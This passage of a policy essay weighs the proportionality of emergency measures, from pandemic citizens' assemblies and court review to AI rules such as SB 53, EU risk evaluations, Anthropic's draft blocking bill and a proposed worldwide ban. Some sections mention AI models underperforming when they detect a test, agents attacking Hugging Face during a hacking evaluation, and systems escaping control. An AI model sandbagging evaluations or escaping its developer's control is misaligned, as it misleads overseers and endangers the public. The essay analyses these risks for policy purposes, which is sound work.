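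The consistency test gives a clearer answer about closures without an end date. In March 2020 a team at Imperial College London described a strategy that would have shut schools for about two-thirds of the time until a vaccine arrived. Critics argued that closures threatened children with catastrophic harm, and Birch thinks this objection would have been very strong against such a plan. A good recovery programme might make up for one or two closures, but it could not undo abuse that a child suffered at home while schools were shut. He guesses that an assembly would have accepted the closures of 2020 and early 2021 but rejected indefinite ones.

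### How real assemblies have done

No citizens' assembly has met at a day's notice to judge an emergency measure. Ireland's assembly spent five weekends on abortion in 2016 and 2017, and France's convention on climate policy took nine months. A standing pool would save the weeks organisers spend on recruitment, but when a virus is spreading freely, infections grow during even a short debate. If they double every three days, they quadruple during a six-day assembly and rise by about 26% during a one-day assembly. It would be safer to let ministers act at once and have the assembly review the measures within a week. A full six-day assembly is better suited to prevention. Birch favours a worldwide ban on the wildlife trade and a pause in research that makes viruses more transmissible, and there is time to put both to an assembly before the next pandemic.

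An early meeting would also avoid the fear that makes people readier to give up their rights in a crisis. An assembly could decide in calm times which measures it would never accept, and a later assembly would have to explain any departure from that decision.

Birch judges the competence of citizens' panels from his own experience. In 2021 and 2022 he answered questions from panels considering whether to edit the genes of farm animals. The citizens deferred to experts on the science but not on values, and they noticed that editing animals to resist disease could entrench intensive farming. He had feared "expertise laundering", in which experts get their own opinions back as the will of the people, but the panels reassured him. This is one participant's impression, and the panels had no deadline. People may also find very small probabilities harder to judge than the treatment of animals.

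The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that an assembly asks everyone else for "uncomprehending deference", because people who did not hear the evidence must accept a conclusion whose reasons they may not share. Birch replies that his assemblies would only advise, and that elected politicians could amend or overrule their advice. If an assembly's advice conflicted with a central promise of the government, he would consider a referendum.

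Public support for an assembly's proposal can be close to the assembly's own or much lower. In Ireland, 64% of the assembly wanted to allow abortion without restriction as to reason, and 66% of voters chose to repeal the constitutional ban in a 2018 referendum. In British Columbia in 2004, an assembly of 160 people voted 146 to 7 for a new voting system, but only 58% of voters backed it the following year, short of the 60% it needed. Politicians can also ignore an assembly's advice. President Macron had promised to pass on the French convention's proposals "without filter", but he dropped or weakened many of them, and the members gave his government 3.3 out of 10 for its response.

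Whoever runs an assembly can steer it by choosing the witnesses or writing the shortlist of options. In 2018 Ireland had to replace seven assembly members because a recruiter had found them through friends and acquaintances rather than at random. Public consultation on the shortlist is a good safeguard, but a one-day assembly would drop it first. A rushed assembly should at least be able to call its own witnesses and add an option that the government left out.

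Threats are hardest for an assembly to judge when the evidence for them is secret. Birch limits his proposal to civil risks such as epidemics, and notes that governments handle military risks with far more secrecy. A plot to release an engineered virus is both a civil and a military risk. The state cannot give thousands of randomly chosen people access to its intelligence, and an assembly that hears only the government's summary cannot tell whether the threat is credible.

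### Courts, reviewers, deadlines and triggers

Courts can examine evidence closely, but usually only after the measure has had its effect. From April to June 2021, a German law known as the emergency brake closed schools and imposed curfews. The Federal Constitutional Court ruled on the closures that November in *Federal pandemic emergency brake II (school closures)* (2021). It recognised a new right to school education, which includes minimum standards, but upheld the closures unanimously, according to *The recognition of a “right to school education” in Germany*. The civil-liberties group Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte complains that in the parallel ruling on curfews the court asked only whether parliament's choices were justifiable, a standard that many measures can meet in a pandemic.

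New Zealand's High Court was more demanding about one part of the country's border policy. Citizens abroad needed a place in a quarantine facility, and the government gave out most places through an online queue that worked like a lottery. In *Grounded Kiwis Group Incorporated v Minister of Health* (2022), the judge found this unjustified because the government could have given priority to the most urgent cases while still protecting public health. Franks Ogilvie's *Case Brief* reports that she accepted the 14-day quarantine itself. The government had already lifted the quarantine rules by then, so the judgment came too late to help people who had been stuck abroad, but it can still guide the design of the next system.

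An independent reviewer with access to secrets can work sooner and see more. In 2016 David Anderson, then Britain's reviewer of terrorism laws, examined the intelligence agencies' powers to collect data in bulk. He and a small security-cleared team studied about 60 cases and found a proven need for three of the four powers. He assessed whether the powers were useful and left Parliament to decide whether they were proportionate. That is close to Birch's division of labour, and a similar reviewer could tell an assembly how credible a secret threat is. The citizens would have to trust the reviewer's assessment, so it matters who can appoint and dismiss the reviewer. The American surveillance board could no longer vote on findings after the president removed three of its members.

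A sunset clause ends a power on a set date unless the legislature renews it, so those who want to keep the power have to make the case for it. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommends time limits and regular reports for emergency powers. Britain's Coronavirus Act of 2020 already had both, but ministers imposed the lockdowns mainly under a public-health law from 1984. The House of Commons first voted on the lockdown rules more than five weeks after they took effect. When it reviewed the Coronavirus Act that September, it debated for 90 minutes and could only keep or reject the temporary powers as a whole.

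Evaluation before renewal helps only if somebody has collected the evidence. Germany's parliament required experts to evaluate its pandemic measures. In July 2022 the experts reported that they lacked the data to judge many of the measures, and that the effect of school closures remained an open question. A better evaluation clause would specify from the start what officials must measure and who will assess the results. Where the danger allows, a government could also introduce a measure in different regions at different times, so that evaluators can compare regions with and without it.

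Restrictions take effect fastest when their triggers are agreed in advance. As DW's *Federal COVID measures were legal* (2021) explains, the German emergency brake applied automatically once infections passed certain levels, so nobody needed the courage to impose it. Curfews began when a district had reported more than 100 new cases per 100,000 people in a week for three days running, and schools closed at 165. The restrictions also ended automatically after five working days below the limit, so no minister could prolong them out of caution.

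But a trigger works only while the number it depends on reflects the danger. Reported cases rise when more people take tests, and once most old people were vaccinated, 165 cases led to far fewer deaths than before. In September 2021 Germany made hospital admissions its main measure instead. A trigger should therefore have its own expiry date. Triggers also need something measurable, such as infections, traces of a pathogen in wastewater or an AI model's score on a test of dangerous abilities, so they can't be based on the number of people secretly planning an attack.

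### Whose tolerance for risk?

Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that a small group of experts should not decide how much danger the world accepts, or what it gives up for safety. Both worked at university institutes that study existential risk, the field they criticize. They say its most influential approach relies on moral views that few people share, such as the view that a permanent halt to technological progress would be a catastrophe comparable to extinction. Somebody who holds such views might accept enormous sacrifices from people alive today. Cremer and Kemp want policy recommendations to go through deliberative assemblies and then be approved by a wider group of citizens, who will bear the risk.

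Cremer and Kemp also distrust what governments do when they are frightened. The threat of nuclear war led the United States to let one person, the president, order a nuclear attack, and to build a vast system of secrecy. They cite a study that found that natural disasters kill more people where the constitution gives the government more emergency powers, even after allowing for the severity of the disaster. The finding is suggestive, but these countries may differ in other ways too. Cremer and Kemp's claim that diverse groups make better decisions than the best experts rests partly on a mathematical model by Lu Hong and Scott Page. The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that the result follows almost trivially from the model's assumptions.

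But delay can itself be catastrophic. The British inquiry estimated that a single week's delay caused 23,000 deaths, which is a strong argument against waiting for two rounds of approval once a virus is spreading. It is a much weaker argument against deliberating about a danger that stays roughly constant. Suppose an engineered pandemic has a 1% chance of happening each year and a new law would halve it. Six days of debate would then add about 1 in 12,000 to the chance of a pandemic. Nine months, as long as the French convention took, would add about 1 in 270. That is a serious added risk, but a government could reduce it by adopting the least intrusive part of the law in the meantime.

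In *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, Porter and Gibbons doubt that democracy always minimises existential risk. Voters have little reason to study complicated dangers, and politicians seeking re-election favour benefits that people will notice soon. Both problems apply more to elections than to assemblies, whose members receive evidence and time to consider it and don't stand for re-election. Porter and Gibbons say that nobody knows whether another system would do better, and that it may be worth experimenting.

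Cremer and Kemp expect citizens to restrain extreme measures, but also report that citizens are often more cautious than their governments. A citizens' assembly could therefore demand more restrictions than experts do, and might reject a technology that would save lives, such as nuclear power. Courts would still have to review whatever the assembly approved, to protect minorities.

A national citizens' assembly represents only one country. If 150 Britons accept the risk of an experiment that could start a pandemic, they accept it on behalf of billions of people who had no vote. In 2021 an assembly of 100 people, chosen by lottery from around the world, discussed climate policy before the UN summit in Glasgow. It showed that a global assembly is possible, but no government was required to respond to it.

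## Are the rules proposed for advanced AI proportionate?

No global body decides how companies may build AI. The existing rules come mainly from California, the US federal government and the European Union, although a disaster could hurt people anywhere. The lightest rules only require companies to publish documents, while the most severe proposal would ban more capable models worldwide.

### Disclosure and size thresholds

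In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophes. He objected that it was not based on enough evidence, and asked a group of experts for advice. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) mostly recommended ways to learn more, such as publishing safety practices, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. The law that followed, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026.

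SB 53 applies to developers who use more than 10²⁶ operations (single additions or multiplications) to train a model. They must publish basic facts about each new model and report serious safety incidents to the state, and they may not punish employees who warn of catastrophic dangers. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for limiting catastrophic risks.

The law forbids hardly anything, so its benefit depends on what people do with the information. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, distinguish "process" rules, which govern how developers work, from "substantive" rules, which limit what they may do with their systems. For food, a nutrition label is a process rule and a ban on an ingredient is a substantive one. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but think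 it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing evidence. They list 15 process rules, including registers of models, incident reports and records of how to shut a system down. As of February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine and the United States one.

Companies have a reason not to collect this evidence voluntarily. An engineer's written warning can help the other side in a lawsuit, and some lawyers advise firms not to write such warnings down. Under a duty to keep records, firms could no longer choose to leave them unwritten.

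Casper and colleagues consider the cost of registering a model practically negligible, since the worst outcome is that some companies do unnecessary paperwork. Other measures on their list, such as independent risk assessments, cost much more, but they respond that the leading developers have already promised to take the most burdensome ones. If companies would keep those promises anyway, a law adds little cost but also little protection. It would mainly guard against companies changing their minds. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, endorsed SB 53 partly because competition could otherwise tempt developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes.

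Even a low-cost rule is disproportionate if it reduces risk too little. In an invented example, ten companies each spend $2 million a year complying with a rule that removes 1% of the risk of a $1 trillion disaster. The rule breaks even if the yearly risk of that disaster is 1 in 500. If the rule removes only 0.1% of the risk, the yearly risk has to be 1 in 50. SB 53's weak penalties make such a small reduction more likely. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. *Anthropic's AI Bill* (Tech Times UK, 2026) links to a report that Anthropic's revenue has reached a rate of $65 billion a year, or about $1 million every eight minutes.

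Opponents also dispute the law's aim. A leaked draft of a Trump executive order, quoted in *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI*, called SB 53 "complex and burdensome" and described the danger behind it as purely speculative. The claim that the danger is speculative would be a stronger objection to a ban than to a duty to report incidents, because the reports would help show whether the claim is true.

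The amount of computation used in training is only a rough guide to danger. LawAI, a legal research institute, warned California that a fixed threshold could soon include harmless models, leave out dangerous ones, or both. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computation needed to train a language model to a given level of ability halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that continued, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need an eighth as many in two years, and SB 53 would no longer cover it. State officials must review the definitions every year, but only the legislature can change the threshold.

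Whether such a crude threshold is acceptable depends on what the rules require when a model crosses it. If a harmless model crosses it by accident, having to register wastes a few hours, while a ban on release could keep a useful product off the market. Casper and colleagues therefore defend computation thresholds for process rules, such as registration, but would want a careful cost-benefit analysis before using them for substantive rules, such as release bans.

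### How much testing is too much?

The EU's AI Act goes further than SB 53. Since August 2025 it has required providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate the "systemic risks" these may pose. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) apply the EU's proportionality test to these evaluations in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*. Several of them work at the European AI Office, which supervises the providers, and others work at organisations that design or run such evaluations, so they may be inclined to think the evaluations worthwhile.

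An evaluation is suitable if it provides at least some information about a risk. It should resemble real conditions, detect differences between models, concern the risk in question and meet scientific standards. A test that every new model passes does not detect differences between them, even if it was a good test when it was written.

Mougan and colleagues judge necessity by plotting the burden of evaluations against their effectiveness. Burden includes money, staff time, computation and intrusion, such as access to sensitive parts of a model. Each method of testing forms a curve, because testers can run the same method for longer or with better tools. An evaluation is necessary for its level of effectiveness if no other evaluation is at least as effective and less burdensome. The table illustrates this with invented numbers and a minimum effectiveness of 25.

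| Evaluation | Burden | Effectiveness (0–100) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice quiz | €5,000 | 10 | Unsuitable |
| Short exercise | €20,000 | 30 | Passes |
| Realistic exercise | €200,000 | 60 | Passes |
| Long exercise with poor tools | €300,000 | 55 | Unnecessary, since the realistic exercise is cheaper and better |
| Large set of realistic exercises | €1 million | 80 | Passes |

Three evaluations pass, and the choice between them at the balancing step depends on how dangerous the model seems, how certain that judgment is, and how large the provider is.

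Mougan and colleagues illustrate the method with a criminal who uses AI to find unknown flaws in open-source software. None of their three tests makes the others unnecessary. The cheapest, HonestCyberEval, shows the model the pieces of code in which researchers have planted flaws. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed without it, but success is only a weak sign of danger. BountyBench comes closer to how human experts work and covers more stages of an attack, but testers have to set up several systems to run it. CyberGym seems to be the most expensive, but its results are the most reliable because it uses the largest and most varied set of flaws.

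A regulator could therefore start with the cheap test and require a more demanding one only if the result is unclear or worrying. Using the invented costs above, suppose every model gets the short exercise, 40% also get the realistic one and 10% also get the large set. The average cost per model is then €200,000 instead of €1 million.

Skipping the expensive tests for models that fail a cheap one is safe only if failure is a sign that the model lacks the dangerous ability. A model that has the ability may still fail because the testers gave it poor tools, or because it detected the test and underperformed. The cheap test would then clear a dangerous model, and nobody would run the expensive ones. Regulators could guard against this by giving the full set of tests to a random sample of the models that fail the first.

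Mougan and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how to measure effectiveness on a single scale, or how to weigh it against burden. A more basic limitation is that their curve measures information rather than safety. Suppose one new model in 1,000 has an unnoticed ability that would cause €5 billion in damage, and a €1 million test reveals it half the time. The test is worth an average of €2.5 million per model if the developer fixes the problem. If the developer can ignore the result and nobody else can stop the model, the test may be worth nothing.

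### Stopping a model

In June 2026 the US government used export controls, which were designed for other purposes, to bar all foreign nationals from Anthropic's most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban included the company's own foreign employees, as Froman recounts in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*. Americans could in theory have kept using the models, but Anthropic suspended them for everyone for weeks, probably because it could not reliably check its users' nationality.

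The order had a legitimate aim, protecting security, but according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the government gave no public explanation for it. Outsiders therefore could not judge whether the order was suitable or whether a milder one, such as blocking certain kinds of request, would have worked. The order affected every user, most of whom had done nothing dangerous. *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* (Frazier, 2026) treats the episode as an exercise of arbitrary power. Officials may have good reasons for saying little at first, since describing a dangerous ability can help attackers. That can justify a few days' silence or a closed hearing, but it hardly justifies exempting officials from ever having to defend the order.

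Two days before Anthropic suspended the models, it proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that governments should be able to block dangerous models, with safeguards against misuse of this power. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, the framework would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in research spending. Fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue.

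The company later turned these ideas into a draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises its terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and it would have to persuade a federal court. *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (Novara Media, 2026) reports that officials would also have to show that nothing else could prevent the catastrophe.

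The two thresholds, which Anthropic took from Californian law, are not very consistent with each other. They are equivalent only if a life is worth $20 million, about twice the usual American figure, and the casualty threshold counts a serious injury the same as a death. But the requirement of imminence matters far more. A model with an even chance of killing 60 people this week would kill 30 people in expectation, while one with a 1-in-1,000 chance of starting a pandemic within three years that kills ten million would kill 10,000. Yet the draft covers the first model much more clearly. Human-rights law requires imminence only when a state suspends rights, not for ordinary restrictions.

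The draft also tilts the court's decision against blocking a model. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judges would have to consider the harm that a blocking order does to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft does not tell them to consider the harm of leaving the model available, which a proportionality test also has to include.

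Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, defends the demanding standard as a guard against abuse. He says the company wants courts to act quickly, as they can with urgent workplace dangers, and that the bar must not be so high that nobody uses the power. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) answers that officials need to be able to stop a model first and argue about it afterwards, because some mistakes with AI cannot be undone. He adds that the workplace-safety law Cimino seems to have in mind lets a court issue a temporary order before hearing from the employer. He also dislikes the June directive, which he thinks did lasting damage to relations with allies and to trust in American technology.

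A short temporary order would meet much of what both sides want. For example, shutting down a model for a week might cost its developer and users $500 million but give investigators the time they need to find out whether it could cause a $1 trillion disaster. The order would be worth making if the chance of the disaster happening that week were above 1 in 2,000. A longer order costs more, and the government should have better evidence by then, so a court can reasonably demand that evidence.

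Mowshowitz also mentions the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as a case for checking the thresholds. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the platform during a test of their hacking skills. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 700 agents took part. The attack would have met the draft's definition only if officials could show that it risked more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. It was still a serious loss of control, and a government trying to prevent a worse one would have had reason to pause those agents.

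The main rival to Anthropic's draft is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. Both would require outside evaluators to assess developers. Under Anthropic's version, the evaluators could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects them to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Both would also override some state laws on advanced AI, including SB 53. An earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A weak federal law could therefore reduce protection by replacing state rules already in force. Anthropic has promised to revise its wording on state laws.

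Londoño (2026), in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, warns that the state's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and puts protected expression at risk. In the James Madison Institute's example, a government that must approve each model might begin by asking for safeguards against hacking, and a later government might ask the company to suppress certain opinions. A company waiting to sell its product would have a strong reason to agree. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* supports compulsory vetting but opposes a standing government veto, which it says already exists in practice. So the lack of a law does not protect companies from the government, as the June directive showed. A narrow statute with published criteria and quick court review would restrict officials more than the present arrangement does.

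By mid-November, Congress had not passed any of these proposals. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were still preparing another bill in September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026). Bills lapse if Congress does not pass them by early January. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londoño, 2026) notes that any new bill would have to survive a presidential veto. Meanwhile, the White House and several leading companies have signed a voluntary commitment, which *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londoño, 2026) describes as a positive step in many ways.

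### A delay of six weeks

Companies can also slow down voluntarily. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (making AI systems act as people intend). No incident prompted the decision, and smaller-scale research would continue.

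Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this would delay dangerous AI capabilities by only two to three days. Part of the reason must be that other companies and much of Anthropic's own research would continue. At that rate, one company would have to hold back for about 17 years to delay the danger by one year. It could not achieve even that, because its rivals would overtake it long before then.

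The estimate measures only the delay, which may be the smaller part of the benefit. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its models harder to steal, that could matter more than two or three days of delay. In Bostrom's model, if research removes a tenth of a 20% risk each year, six more weeks of it would lower the risk by 0.24 percentage points, and two or three days by less than 0.02. The true benefit probably lies between the two, because the work makes only one company's models safer.

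The burden is also light. It falls mostly on Anthropic's investors and customers, and nobody loses any rights. The main new risk is that a less careful company takes the lead, which is unlikely after six weeks but would be a serious concern after a year.

A joint pause would avoid that problem. In August Senator Bernie Sanders asked the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for one. Londoño (2026) rejects it as the wrong solution in *Senator Sanders’ Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues*. Rivals who agree to hold back a product may also break competition law, so a lasting pause would probably need legislation, and even then companies abroad could continue.

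### A worldwide ban

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want every country to stop developing advanced AI. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers train AI systems but cannot choose what the systems end up wanting. In their view, a system far more capable than people would pursue its own aims at humanity's expense, and disclosure and testing would come too late because nobody would get a second chance to correct the mistake.

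The institute has drafted a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Aaron Scher and colleagues, 2025), which the United States and China would lead. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require supervision of those above 10²². Owners of more than 16 leading AI chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in places that inspectors can monitor. People could keep using existing AI systems.

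| Measure | Status | Training computation covered | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | More than 10²⁶ | Publish and report |
| EU AI Act | In force | More than 10²⁵ (presumed to pose systemic risk) | Evaluate and reduce risks |
| Anthropic's framework | Proposal | More than 10²⁵, large companies only | Independent tests, possible blocking |
| Treaty draft | Proposal | More than 10²⁴ | Ban |

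The strictest measure thus has the lowest threshold. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 20 times the treaty's computing limit to train, by Epoch AI's estimate. Under the treaty, a company could not train a similar model from scratch today, although few people consider GPT-4 a threat to humanity. The low limit leaves a margin for better training methods, which could produce equally capable models with less computation.

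The treaty's limits on research address the same concern. If the computation needed for a given ability kept halving every eight months, then after four years developers could stay below 10²⁴ operations and still build a model that would take 64 times as many operations today. The treaty would therefore restrict research into more efficient training, and into ways of spreading a training run across computers that inspectors could not find. Yudkowsky and Soares would also make it illegal to publish research on more powerful and efficient AI techniques. A government could instead lower the limit every year, but it would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers. So if a ban on training is justified, some limit on research is probably necessary to make it last.

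These limits on research are the heaviest burden on liberty in the proposal. Because ideas are harder to contain than chips, officials enforcing a ban on publication would have to read what computer scientists write and decide which mathematics is dangerous. Researchers in neighbouring fields might avoid useful questions for fear of breaking the law. Inspecting chips is much milder than monitoring people, and resembles the controls on plutonium. Sixteen leading chips cost around $500,000, so the chip rule would affect companies and universities but few individuals.

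The ban could still pass a cost-benefit test. Suppose it costs the world 5% of its output, about $6 trillion a year, for 20 years, or $120 trillion in total. Valuing the lives of today's 8.2 billion people at $2 million each puts the loss from extinction at $16.4 quadrillion. If the ban halves the risk of extinction, it breaks even when that risk is about 1.5%, which lies between the median forecasts of good forecasters (0.38%) and AI experts (3%). Yudkowsky and Soares think catastrophe is close to certain if development continues, so for them the lost output hardly matters.

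But the two assumptions about the ban's effect, the half and the 20 years, are generous. A secret project could defeat the ban, and if the ban removed only a tenth of the risk, the break-even point would rise to 7.3%. If researchers did not use the time to make AI safer, the ban would only postpone the danger. Yudkowsky and Soares also want states to be ready to destroy any data centre that defies the agreement, even one belonging to a nuclear power. If this policy added one percentage point to the chance of a war that killed a tenth of humanity, the expected cost would increase by another $16 trillion and the original break-even point would rise to about 1.7%.

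Whether a milder measure would be enough is harder to settle. If a developer can recognise a dangerous system before it escapes control, then tests and a power to stop models could prevent the catastrophe with a much smaller burden. If the first serious failure cannot be reversed, they could not. Nobody has shown which is true of systems much more capable than people.

### Preparing for failure instead

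Narayanan and Kapoor expect that people will have time to correct mistakes. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity, which took decades to change how factories worked. Companies and public bodies adopt AI slowly where errors are dangerous, which gives them time to find faults and keep control. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer resilience (measures that help society withstand and recover from harm) to what they call nonproliferation (keeping powerful AI in few hands).

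Part of their argument is that defences work best outside the model. A model asked to write a marketing email has no information about whether the text will go to customers or to victims of fraud, but a spam filter can check where the message came from and how many people receive it. A company can also use AI to find the flaws in its own software before attackers do. These defences work whichever model an attacker uses, including one built in a country with no rules.

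They also argue that nonproliferation is brittle. Training a model of a given ability gets cheaper every year, so more people can do it, and a society that has relied on keeping AI scarce will be unprepared. Meanwhile, restrictions leave the technology with a few companies, so a single fault or theft affects everyone who depends on them. This is a good argument against relying on a ban alone, but it is weaker against a ban that gives society time to build better defences.

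Resilience policies restrict very little because they are mostly spending on cybersecurity, public health and research. Narayanan and Kapoor also support incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Casper and colleagues criticise Narayanan and Kapoor's refusal to act on estimates of future risk, but agree with them on these less burdensome rules.

Recent events count partly against the expectation of slow change. According to LawAI, Trahan decided to support a federal law after Anthropic announced how well its Mythos model could hack. The attack by agents on Hugging Face did not depend on cautious institutions adopting them. But Hugging Face survived the attack and outsiders were able to investigate it, as resilience is meant to allow.

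In the basic comparison, resilience lowers the loss *L* and a ban lowers the probability *p*. If failures from which people can recover have a 10% chance each year of costing $1 trillion, halving that loss is worth $50 billion a year. Resilience would do nothing about a failure that kills everybody. Halving the probability of such a failure would also be worth $50 billion a year if that probability were about 1 in 160,000 a year, and more if it were higher. But the imagined ban would cost $6 trillion a year, which would be worthwhile only if the yearly probability were above about 1 in 1,400. Between those two probabilities, extinction is the larger danger but a worldwide ban costs too much, so governments would have to look for cheaper ways to reduce the risk.
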